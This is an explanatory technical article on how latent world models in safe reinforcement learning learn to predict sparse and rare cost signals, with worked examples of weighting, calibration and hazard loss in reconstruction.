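# Learning sparse and rare cost signals in latent world models

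## How a world model learns to predict cost

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or danger, such as a collision, and which the agent must keep below a limit. Some agents do part of their learning inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. These agents can try dangerous actions in simulation without causing real damage. This only helps if the world model predicts the danger, which it has to learn to do from data in which dangerous events may be rare.

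The running example is a wheeled robot that must drive to a goal on a flat floor. A circular hazard zone lies near its path, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside the circle and 0 for every other step. This is a simplified version of the Goal task in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated safety tasks. The original task has several obstacles, and the goal moves to a new random place whenever the robot reaches it.

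### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as the standard for the field. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a limit that a human chooses. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With a single cost, the agent has to find the policy that solves

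$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many episodes. (Many papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1.)

The robot incurs an indicator cost, which is 1 if its position is in the set of harmful positions and 0 if not. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses the same rule for a robot that enters a hazard or touches a fragile object. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) points out that an indicator cost turns the constraint into a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the conventional limit of 25 allows the robot to spend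 an average of up to 2.5% of its time in the circle. Because the bound applies only to the average, a robot under a limit of 2 could stay out of the circle for 99 episodes, spend 200 steps in it in the hundredth, and still comply.

Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a penalty from the reward because nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Costs are conventionally a 0 or 1 indicator, but they need not be. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes costs that grow as the agent moves deeper into a hazard, which carry more information per step than an indicator does.

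The cost is measured at a single step. The cost critic is a network that estimates the future cost under the agent's current policy. The constraint limits the average total cost per episode to $d$. Suppose the robot is just outside the circle, and its policy will take it straight across in eight steps and never back. Its current cost is 0 and an accurate cost critic outputs roughly 8, but neither number is enough to tell whether the policy meets the constraint.

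### Sparse, rare and delayed costs

A cost is sparse when it is zero on most time steps. If a robot spends ten steps of every 1,000-step episode inside a forbidden circle, 99% of the recorded costs are zero, but 500 episodes still supply 5,000 examples of a violation. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) study both a sparse, irreversible cost, incurred when a unit is lost in a StarCraft battle, and a dense, reversible one, incurred when a simulated robot breaks a speed limit.

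A violation is rare when the training data contain few examples of it or none. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) constructs such a case from the same kind of robot and goal. There the robot suffers a penalty inside the hazard only with a fixed probability at each step, so with a low probability it can cross many times and record nothing bad. (The penalty in that experiment reduces the reward; there is no separate cost.)

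A cost is delayed when the decisive action comes well before the violation. If a robot needs twenty steps to brake, its mistake comes at least twenty steps before it enters a forbidden area, and all the costs in between are 0. An estimator of the current step's cost can correctly predict each of those zeros without warning of the violation. Delay is mainly a problem for the cost critic, or for a planner that has to look far enough ahead.

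### The recurrent state-space model

Most of the agents in this literature use the same type of world model, the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for an agent called PlaNet. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent, DreamerV3, which uses a refined version. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds cost prediction to DreamerV3.

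1. An encoder takes the observation $o_t$, for instance a camera image, and compresses it.
2. A recurrent network updates a memory, the recurrent state, from its previous value, the previous compressed representation and the previous action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
3. The posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ is a probability distribution over the new representation $z_t$, given both the memory and the current observation.
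4. The prior $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ is a distribution over the same representation, given the memory alone.
5. A decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$, the memory and the representation together.
6. A reward head and a cost head, both small networks, predict the current reward and the current cost from the same latent state.

Simulation is possible because the prior, unlike the posterior, doesn't need an image. While the robot is driving, a new image arrives at every step and the posterior can use it. To predict what would happen if the robot turned left, the model has to draw $\hat z_t$ from the prior, because no image of the result exists.

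Hafner and colleagues divide the latent state into a deterministic part and a random part. They argue that a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, which makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit, while a purely random one has trouble retaining information over many steps. In their design, all information from the observation has to pass through the sampled representation, $z_t$, which is much smaller than the image. In SafeDreamer, $z_t$ consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each, whereas a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. When the hazard circle is in view, its position has to fit into those 48 variables. Once the robot turns away and the circle is out of view, only the recurrent state can carry that position forward.

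The decoder is used only in training, to make the latent state retain what the observation shows, while the cost head is used in both training and simulation. Shmueli and Shperberg, who added a cost head to an existing multi-agent model, explain that without one, nothing in training pushes the latent state to encode cost, so a cost critic would have to estimate cost from a representation that lacks it. Some information about a hazard may still survive because it helps to reconstruct the image or predict the reward.

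### What the training loss penalises

Training draws short sequences from a store of past experience, the replay buffer, and adjusts all the networks of the world model at once to reduce a single number. In Huang and colleagues that number is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \alpha_q \mathrm{KL}[z_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)] + \alpha_p \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat z_t] - \beta_o \ln O_\phi(o_t \mid s_t) - \beta_r \ln R_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta_c \ln C_\phi(c_t \mid s_t) \Big).$$

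Here φ is the set of adjustable parameters, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant during differentiation, so minimizing a KL term that contains it adjusts only the other distribution.

The first term, with weight 0.1, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which favours representations that can be predicted from history alone. The second, with weight 0.5, pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict the next representation without the next image. On their own, both terms could be minimised by a representation that never changes, which is perfectly predictable but contains no information. To prevent this, DreamerV3 switches off each term when it falls below a small threshold, so that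 the rest of the loss dominates.

The remaining loss terms are for the observation, the reward and the cost. Each term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded value. If the robot was inside the circle on a given step, the recorded cost is 1. The cost term is then about 0.1 if the cost head assigned that value a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it assigned 0.01. If the robot was outside the circle, assigning a probability of 0.01 to a cost of 1 gives a term of only about 0.01. The loss therefore penalizes a single confident miss heavily, but it weights all steps equally unless the designer adds class weights that make unsafe steps count for more.

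All three weights, $\beta_o$, $\beta_r$ and $\beta_c$, are 1.0, but equal weights do not imply equal influence on the latent state. When the likelihood of an image is a product over its pixels, as in PlaNet, the observation term sums thousands of contributions at every step, while the cost term adds only one.

### Two uses of an imagined rollout

Once the model is partly trained, the agent can use it to generate imagined rollouts. The agent starts from the latent state that the posterior infers from a real observation. It then picks an action, updates the recurrent state, draws the next representation from the prior, and repeats. The reward head and the cost head predict reward and cost at each imagined step. SafeDreamer's rollouts are 15 steps long.

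Anything beyond the last step is left to the critics. For cost, Huang and colleagues compute a return backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$C^\lambda(s_t) = C_\phi(s_t) + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^\lambda(s_{t+1})\big),$$

and at the final step they use the cost critic's own estimate $V$. The discount γ is 0.997, and λ, at 0.95, sets how far the calculation relies on the imagined costs as against the critic. These returns are also the targets on which the critic trains. It follows that the cost critic is not an independent check on the cost head: if the head outputs 0 inside the circle, the critic learns that driving into the circle is cheap.

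The agent can use rollouts to choose actions at decision time. PlaNet does this with the cross-entropy method, which starts from a broad distribution over action sequences, samples many candidates, scores each with a rollout, and keeps the best. It then fits a new distribution to those and samples again. After a few rounds, the agent carries out only the first action, takes a new observation, and plans again. SafeDreamer's online version samples 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of 6 rounds, so one decision takes 45,000 imagined steps, each with its own predicted cost. If enough sequences have a predicted cost under the limit, it ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.

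Planning at every step is slow, so the other approach is to train a policy in the background on imagined rollouts and let it act directly. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that such a policy may never query the world model after deployment, but can retain the biases of the rollouts it learned from.

Background training needs a way to trade reward against cost, and the common device is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost. The policy maximises expected reward minus $\lambda_p$ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit, and the price itself moves during training. In the simplest form of the rule that As and colleagues use,

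$$\lambda_p \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_p + \mu\,(J^C - d)\big),$$

where $J^C$ is the current estimate of total cost and μ a step size. With a limit of 2, an estimated cost of 7 and a step size of 0.1, a price of 0.5 rises to 1.0. A policy that stays under the limit sees the price drift back towards zero. Too high a price has its own failure: when Shmueli and Shperberg fixed it at five times the level at which cost and reward count equally, their StarCraft agents avoided combat and won no battles.

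SafeDreamer's background version estimates $J^C$ from imagined rollouts, so a model that misses violations also lowers the penalty weight on them. Shmueli and Shperberg instead set the weight from the cost of real episodes, which keeps it tied to the actual constraint. Their method is unaffected if the model understates all costs by the same factor. Raising the weight does not help when the model misses a violation, because if the model predicts the same cost for crossing the circle as for going round it, the policy still has no reason to go round.

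### Where a violation can get lost

Wang and colleagues divide the loop from data to decision and back into six stages and follow errors from one stage into the next. For the robot and its circle, a violation can drop out at any of these points:

- The data: the recorded episodes include no drive through the circle, so the cost head has no example of a cost of 1 to fit.
- The latent state: the camera image shows the circle, but the representation omits it, or the recurrent state loses it after the robot turns away.
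- The cost head: the latent state does place the robot inside the circle, and the head still outputs a cost near 0.
- The predicted next state: the prior puts the imagined robot beside the circle when the real one would be in it, and the cost head correctly scores the wrong state as safe.
- The planner's choice: the search favours sequences with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so among thousands of candidates it tends to pick out those whose cost the model has underestimated, or whose violation falls after the fifteenth step.

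## What rare violations do to the training of a cost predictor

Suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 time steps, 100 of them inside the hazard circle. A cost head that labels every step safe is then correct 99% of the time but misses every violation. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* warns that neural networks that classify states as safe or unsafe can fail this way, because violations are such a small part of the data that a network can ignore them and still score well.

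### Measuring a cost head

A cost head usually outputs the probability that a step is unsafe. Counting its errors requires a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the head flags the step as unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe steps that the head flags. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe steps left unflagged, so each class counts for half of the result, however few steps it contains. The table compares three imaginary heads on the robot's 10,000 steps.

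| Head | Unsafe steps flagged (of 100) | Safe steps flagged (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | undefined | 50% |
| Selective | 60 | 20 | 99.4% | 60% | 75% | 79.9% |
| Cautious | 90 | 990 | 90.0% | 90% | 8.3% | 90% |

The cautious head has the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest recall. It flags 90% of unsafe steps and only 10% of safe ones, but safe steps are so much more common that it raises eleven false alarms for every violation it detects. If half of all steps were unsafe, the same head would have a precision of 90%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of violations in the test data.

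A head is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the steps to which it assigns a 20% chance of a violation should be violations. A calibrated head can still be poor at detecting violations. A head that outputs 0.01 for each of the 10,000 steps is calibrated, but its output contains no information about where the circle is.

How much each measure matters depends on the planner. The planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* uses a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, and discards action sequences with a predicted violation as long as some other sequence has none. The classifier needs high recall, and enough precision to leave the planner some sequences to choose from. SafeDreamer's planner adds up predicted costs and compares the total with a limit, so it can use small probabilities, but only if they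 are calibrated.

### What the loss favours when the latent state is ambiguous

Suppose the latent state is too coarse to show whether the robot is just inside the circle or just outside it, and a share $p$ of the steps with that latent state are unsafe. The cost head has to give the same output $q$ for all of them. Its average cross-entropy loss, which is the cost term in SafeDreamer's training loss if the head outputs a simple probability, is

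$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and its average squared error would be

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

Both losses are lowest at $q = p$. If a fifth of the ambiguous steps are unsafe, the best output for them is 0.2 under either loss, so a threshold of 0.5 misses every unsafe step among them. If the latent state contains no information about the hazard, the best output is 0.01 everywhere, and the head behaves like the "always safe" head in the table.

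Neither squared error nor cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted cost is zero, although squared error is almost as low there as at its minimum. A head that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0099 for a head that always outputs the true rate. The differences are much larger under cross-entropy, which averages 0.056 per step for a constant output at the true rate and 0.092 for a constant output of 0.0001, and is infinite for a constant output of 0.

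The two losses also differ in how strongly they correct a confident miss. Many classifiers end in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the head assigns a probability of 0.01 to a step that was a violation, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input has magnitude 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.02 under squared error. A head with a sigmoid and a squared-error loss can therefore stay wrong about violations for a long time.

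Imbalance also limits how far the cost loss can fall when the world model learns to predict the hazard. Going from no information to perfect prediction lowers the average cross-entropy by 0.693 nats if half of the steps are unsafe, but only by 0.056 nats if 1% are. This smaller possible reduction gives the cost term less influence on what the latent state retains.

The gradient is noisy as well as weak. SafeDreamer updates its world model on batches of 64 sequences, each 16 steps long. If every 1,000-step episode contains one ten-step drive through the circle, a random sequence has about a 2.5% chance of overlapping that drive, and about 20% of batches contain no unsafe steps. If only one episode in ten contains such a drive, about 85% of batches contain no unsafe steps.

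### A small share and a small number

Imbalance and sparsity describe the proportion of steps that are violations, while scarcity and rarity describe the number of violations. A long log can be imbalanced and still contain many varied violations. A log of ten steps with five violations is balanced but nearly useless for training, because it contains only five examples of a violation.

A log with no violations at all is the extreme case of scarcity, and it proves less than it seems to. If each of $n$ steps were an independent trial with a violation rate $r$, the chance of a clean log would be $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean log at least 5% of the time is

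$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. For 10,000 clean steps it is 0.03%, or 0.3 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

Consecutive steps are not independent, however, because a robot that is far from the circle now will still be far from it a step later. If the 10,000 steps come from ten episodes and only the episodes are independent, the calculation has to use $n = 10$, which gives a bound of 26% on the share of episodes that contain a violation. The bound also holds only for the policy that collected the data. A planner that tries new routes may reach the circle much more often.

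Scarcity also makes recall hard to measure. By the same formula, a head that detects ten out of ten independent violations could still have a true recall as low as 74%. If the ten unsafe steps all come from one drive through the circle, they amount to little more than one observation.

Weighting unsafe steps more heavily cannot make up for missing ones. If the log contains no unsafe steps, the weight has no effect. If it contains one drive through the circle from the south, a large weight makes the head fit that drive more closely but adds no information about what the circle looks like from the north.

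### A safer policy records fewer violations

In online training, the policy that learns from the cost head also collects the head's future training data. As the policy learns to avoid unsafe states, it records fewer violations. Yarden As and colleagues observed this with LAMBDA, their agent that learns a cost function along with its world model. The data became less balanced during training because the agent saw fewer unsafe states. In a navigation task with many obstacles, 4.3% of all training steps were unsafe, compared with 0.9% of steps in the evaluation after training. The share was lower in evaluation in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, a box-pushing task, it was 1.7% in training and 2.1% in evaluation.

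The cost limit affects how far the supply of new violations for training can fall. LAMBDA's limit of 25 allows far more new violations than SafeDreamer's limit of 2, and a policy that reaches zero cost adds none.

Old violations remain in the replay buffer for a while, but their share shrinks. If the first 100,000 steps contain 3,000 violations and the policy commits none after that, the share falls from 3% to 0.3% by the millionth step. A buffer of fixed size may lose the examples entirely. Huang and colleagues ran an earlier image-based agent, Safe SLAC, with a buffer of 200,000 entries. If such a buffer discards its oldest entries first, every violation from the start of training is gone after 200,000 new entries.

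The cost head's output can then drift towards 0 near the circle, since little or nothing in its current data contradicts it. Online training partly corrects this error, because the policy drives into the circle again and the head learns from the new violations. But this correction requires real violations, and it isn't available to an agent that learns from a fixed log or has finished training. There may also be few violations to learn from. On one task, the robust cross-entropy method recorded an average of only 7 in the first 10,000 training steps.

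Another option is to collect violations where they do no harm. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* suggests using simulation or historical records of unsafe events, because having a real robot repeatedly violate its constraints would be unrealistic. *SafeDojo* (2026) follows this approach, using a learned video model to train a policy for robot arms that follow ordinary-language instructions and must avoid obstacles. All of its collision data come from simulation. The data set is fixed and contains 1,500 trajectories for each of four groups of tasks, half of them with a collision. For experiments on a real arm, it adds only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

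A fixed data set keeps its examples as the policy becomes safer, but nobody updates them. If the improved policy moves the arm along new paths, the network has to predict collisions at positions that the old trajectories may not cover.

### Giving unsafe steps more weight

The simplest remedy for imbalance is to multiply the loss on every unsafe step by a weight $w$ greater than 1. For an ambiguous latent state, the average cross-entropy becomes

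$$-wp \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative is zero where $wp/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

If the true probability of a violation is $p = 0.01$ and violations have weight $w = 99$ in the loss, the predictor's best output is 0.5. With the same weight, a true probability of 0.001 becomes 0.09, and a true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.92. Squared error weighted the same way gives the same best outputs.

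Unlike this class weight, $\beta_c$ multiplies the whole cost term in SafeDreamer's loss, so it scales safe and unsafe steps equally. A larger $\beta_c$ increases the influence of cost on the latent state, but the best output for any given latent state is still $p$.

The shift caused by a class weight is easy to undo. The weight multiplies the odds, $q/(1-q)$, by $w$, so dividing the odds by $w$ restores the original probability:

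$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

For an output of 0.5 and a weight of 99, this gives 0.01 again. In a network that ends in a sigmoid, subtracting $\ln w$, about 4.6 here, from the sigmoid's input makes the same correction. The correction is exact only if training has reached the minimum of the weighted loss, so a designer should still check calibration on held-out data that contain violations at their natural rate.

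Weighting can help even if the correction restores the old probability. It would have no benefit with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible head and a fixed latent state. But training runs are finite, and larger gradients on the few unsafe steps can make the head learn from them sooner. A small network may also be unable to fit every step, and the weight moves its errors towards safe steps. In a world model, the cost loss also trains the encoder, so a class weight can change which details of the image the latent state retains, and correcting the output afterwards doesn't reverse that.

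### Planning with weighted costs

An uncorrected shift gives the planner inflated probabilities. This does not change which of two single steps looks more dangerous, but it can change which of two routes does, because planners add up costs over many steps.

Suppose one route has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a violation, so its expected cost is 0.1. Another has one step with a 30% chance and nine with no risk, so its expected cost is 0.3. With a weight of 99 on violations in the training loss, the predicted cost of the first route is 5 and that of the second is about 0.98. The planner prefers the second route, although its real expected cost is three times as high.

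The weighting also means that the predicted totals can no longer be compared with the cost limit. Huang and colleagues' planner averages the predicted cost over the 15 imagined steps and multiplies it by the length of an episode, with a discount very close to 1. With a limit of 2 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a sequence qualifies only if its average predicted cost is below 0.002. A sequence in a low-risk area of the floor, with an estimate of 0.001 per step, would qualify. A weight of 99 raises that estimate to 0.09, which the planner scales up to 90. If every sequence exceeds the limit in this way, predicted reward no longer affects the choice.

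Huang and colleagues chose a limit of 2 instead of 0 because of a milder version of this problem. Their cost model and cost critic may output a very small positive number even in a safe state. With a limit of 0, there might be no qualifying sequences, and the planner would then be too conservative to make progress.

An uncorrected weight can be a reasonable choice for a planner that uses a threshold. Flagging a step when the weighted output is above 0.5 is the same as flagging it when the true probability is above $1/(1+w)$, which is 1% for a weight of 99. That is the right threshold if a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the weight is usually set from the ratio of safe to unsafe steps in the data, which is unrelated to how bad a missed violation is.

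### What the experiments with weights found

There is little direct evidence on how weighting unsafe steps more heavily affects cost prediction in latent world models. The cost model of As and colleagues is a binary classifier, because they know in advance that costs in their tasks are either 0 or 1. They give unsafe steps a higher weight to offset the growing imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, but their table of settings does not include the weight's value, and none of their ablation experiments removes it.

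Huang and colleagues varied the weight of unsafe steps in SafeDreamer's cost loss. They trained the background version of the agent for 1 million steps on a navigation task and ran a similar experiment for 2 million steps on a version of the task with more obstacles. The weight affected how the agent's cost fell during training, but they conclude only that a "higher weight might aid in the cost's reduction." They hypothesize that costs are unevenly distributed and that a weight offsets this and speeds up the convergence of the cost model. Results on the harder task were similar, but the researchers recommend tuning the weight to the distribution of costs in each environment.

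The experiment measures the cost that the agent incurs, so its result has two possible explanations. A higher weight may help the cost head distinguish unsafe states from safe ones. Or it may just raise predicted costs everywhere, as the formula implies, and make the policy more cautious without improving its knowledge of where the hazards are. Distinguishing the two would require measuring recall and false alarms directly, or correcting the predictions for this increase before the policy learns from them. If the agent's cost still fell after the correction, better detection would be the more likely explanation.

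*SafeDojo* uses a class weight for one of its two heads. The success head classifies each video frame by whether the robot has completed its task. Successful frames are sparse, so the loss weights them by the ratio of unsuccessful to successful frames in the training data. The contact head predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. Its loss is ordinary binary cross-entropy over the valid steps, and the description of its training mentions no class weight.

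This arrangement makes some sense given how SafeDojo uses the outputs. It compares the task rewards of 16 trajectories and rescales them within the group, so inflated success probabilities do limited damage. It rescales costs within the group too, but it also compares their average with a fixed budget to set the penalty. A class weight on contact would have inflated that average. SafeDojo does not present the difference between the heads as a deliberate choice, and it includes no experiment with a weighted contact head.

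### Balancing the data

A designer can change the proportion of unsafe steps in the training data instead of changing the loss. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* keeps safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers, which lets it cap the number of safe steps per unsafe step when it trains its cost model. If the cap were three to one, training would use 300 of the robot's 9,900 safe steps. This is equivalent to a class weight of 33, so it moves the best output for a true probability of 0.01 to 0.25, and the same correction applies.

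Discarding safe steps can also cause false alarms. The 9,600 discarded steps may include unusual but harmless situations, such as driving close to a wall that looks like a hazard from a certain angle. A classifier that wasn't trained on these situations is more likely to flag them as unsafe. Drawing a new sample of safe steps for each round of training reduces the problem.

The cost model is a LightGBM classifier, an ensemble of 400 decision trees. A decision tree sorts its input through a series of questions, such as whether an obstacle is closer than half a metre. LightGBM adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The paper justifies the choice by describing the method as robust to imbalanced data and noting that it needs little computation.

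It is hard to say how well this would work in a latent world model. The classifier receives the coordinates of nearby objects relative to the robot, so the distance to a hazard is easy to compute from its input. A cost head that works from images depends on the encoder to preserve that distance. Decision trees also cannot pass gradients back to an encoder, so a LightGBM classifier on top of a latent state would not train the encoder to retain hazards. Every model-based method in the paper's comparison uses the same classifier, so the results do not show how much the trees or the buffers contributed.

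*SafeDojo* balances whole trajectories, which can leave the individual steps highly imbalanced. In one test task, a robot must put a milk carton into a basket. SafeDojo's starting policy hit the obstacle in 38% of episodes and averaged 1.06 contact steps per episode, or about 2.8 per episode with a collision. Episodes lasted about 255 steps. If the training trajectories resemble these episodes and half of them contain a collision, only about 0.5% of the training steps involve contact. The same estimate gives about 9% for a task with a chocolate pudding, where collisions last much longer.

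### Focal loss

Focal loss is a variant of cross-entropy that originated in object detection, where most of an image is background. It reduces the loss on examples that the network already classifies well. It multiplies the usual loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$ for an unsafe step and by $q^\gamma$ for a safe step. Here γ is not the discount factor, and it is commonly set to 2.

With that choice, a safe step with an output of 0.01 keeps a ten-thousandth of its loss, while a missed violation with the same output keeps 98%. The many steps where the robot is far from the circle then contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on violations and on safe steps that look like them. The designer does not need to know the ratio of safe to unsafe steps, which helps if the ratio changes during training.

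Like a class weight, focal loss distorts probabilities. For a latent state whose true violation probability is $p = 0.01$, the average focal loss is lowest at an output of about 0.15, while for $p = 0.5$ it is lowest at 0.5. Because the size of the shift depends on $p$, subtracting a constant before the sigmoid does not remove it. The designer has to numerically invert the mapping from true probability to output, or recalibrate the head on separate data.

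### Smoothing labels over time

When a violation is brief, squared error can penalise a model more for predicting it at slightly the wrong time than for missing it entirely. Suppose the robot touches a fragile object for a single step, so the recorded costs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the model predicts the contact one step early, as 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, its total squared error is 2. If it predicts no contact at all, the error is only 1.

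Smoothing replaces each recorded cost with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ change the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0. A prediction of the same shape that comes one step early now has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.375 for predicting zero throughout. The weights add up to 1, so the total cost of the episode stays the same unless the violation is at the first or last step.

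However, a smoothed label no longer depends only on the current state. When the robot is right next to the object, the label is ¼ if the robot touches the object on the next step and 0 if it turns away. The head therefore partly learns what the old policy tended to do from there, and a new policy may behave differently. Smoothing also makes little difference to a ten-step drive through the circle, where it changes only the labels around entry and exit. It doesn't help with scarcity either, since it spreads each recorded violation over more steps without adding new violations.

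Averaging costs over a trajectory can also make short violations look negligible. Three steps of certain contact in a 240-step trajectory give an average cost of only 0.0125. *SafeDojo* instead averages the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, which gives about 0.19 for the same trajectory. This is still slightly below its budget of 0.2, so SafeDojo would lower the penalty weight on cost even if every trajectory in a group contained a three-step collision that the contact head predicted perfectly.

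### Targets for the cost critic

The cost critic has a related difficulty, because its target may be 0 from most states and large from a few. Yarden As and colleagues train their critics with squared error. If the critic predicts 0, a total cost of 100 produces 10,000 times the loss of a total cost of 1, so a few high-cost rollouts can dominate an update.

Huang and colleagues say that sparse and unevenly distributed costs make it hard to learn these values by direct regression. They adopt techniques from DreamerV3 to deal with this. The first step is to compress the target with the symmetric logarithm,

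$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns 100 into about 4.6 and leaves 0 unchanged. The critic then treats the task as classification. It divides the range from −20 to 20 into bins and outputs a probability for each bin. A target that falls between two bins is split between them in proportion to how close it is to each, which is why the encoding has the name "two-hot". If the bins were one unit apart, a future cost of 8 would become 2.2 after compression, with a weight of 0.8 on the bin at 2 and 0.2 on the bin at 3. The size of the gradient no longer grows with the size of the target.

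SafeDreamer converts the bin probabilities back into a cost by averaging the bins and then reversing the logarithm, which understates rare, large costs. Suppose a state leads to a total cost of 100 with a probability of 1% and to no cost otherwise. Its expected cost is 1, which a perfectly trained squared-error critic would output. Even with correct bin probabilities, SafeDreamer's average on the logarithmic scale would be 0.046, which converts back to a cost of about 0.05. Converting each bin to a cost before averaging would give 1. In practice the understatement may be smaller, because the critic's targets include its own estimates, which already average over several outcomes. Huang and colleagues do not report its size.

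They describe these techniques for the critics, not for the cost head.

### How well a trained head detects contact

*SafeDojo* evaluates its contact head separately from the policy, using held-out data. During this test, the video model generates the head's inputs from its own earlier predictions, as it does during policy training. The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that the head scores a randomly chosen contact step higher than a randomly chosen step without contact. Random guessing would give 50%. The head achieves between 91.3% and 97.0% across task groups, with the lowest result on the longest tasks.

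These figures show that the head ranks steps well, but SafeDojo does not report its recall or precision. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of contact steps in the data, and it does not measure calibration, since it only compares scores. If the scores of safe and unsafe steps follow two bell curves of equal width, a head with a ROC-AUC of 96.5% can flag 90% of violations while also flagging 10% of safe steps. These are the rates of the cautious head in the table, which raises eleven false alarms per detected violation when 1% of steps are unsafe.

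The contact head is still useful in SafeDojo. In an ablation on one task, removing the head lowered the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision from 48% to 38%. A cost head in an online agent may have fewer violations to learn from. The contact head learned from 750 collision trajectories per group of tasks, and this number did not fall as the policy improved.

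## Why a latent state trained on reconstruction can lose the hazard

A cost head can only use what the latent state contains. The encoder can drop the hazard circle while compressing the camera image, even when the circle is clearly visible. If it does, no threshold or correction applied to the head's output can recover the circle.

### A small hazard in a large image

SafeDreamer's decoder must reconstruct the whole image from the latent state, and every pixel has equal weight in the loss. A hazard that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image takes up about 0.4% of it. If the hazard appears in 1% of frames, it accounts for about 0.004% of all the pixels to be reconstructed.

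Leaving the hazard out of the reconstruction barely changes the loss. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the hazard differs from the floor by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, a decoder that draws floor in place of a 16-pixel hazard makes a squared error of 16 × 3 × 0.25 = 12 on each frame that shows it. If the hazard appears in one frame in 100, that averages 0.12 per frame. An error of 0.003 in every colour value of every frame would add about the same amount, and 0.003 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

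A latent state can lose the hazard mainly because training favours encoding whatever reduces the loss most, not because the state is too small. The 48 variables in SafeDreamer's representation, with 48 possible values each, can carry at most 48 × log₂ 48 ≈ 268 bits per step, and specifying which cell of a 16 by 16 grid contains the hazard takes only 8. But everything else in the image has to be encoded in the same bits.

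Distance makes this worse because an obstacle that fills 16 by 16 pixels from one metre away fills only 4 by 4 from four metres. The obstacle is therefore hardest to preserve when the robot has the most time to avoid it.

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) warn that compact discrete representations may lose a distant pedestrian or a traffic light. More latent variables reduce the loss of detail but need more computation. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts images directly, and they attribute its higher scores in some Atari games to better modelling of critical details. It did worse in other games, such as Bank Heist, where it scored 20 against DreamerV3's 649. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object among the things that excessive abstraction may discard.

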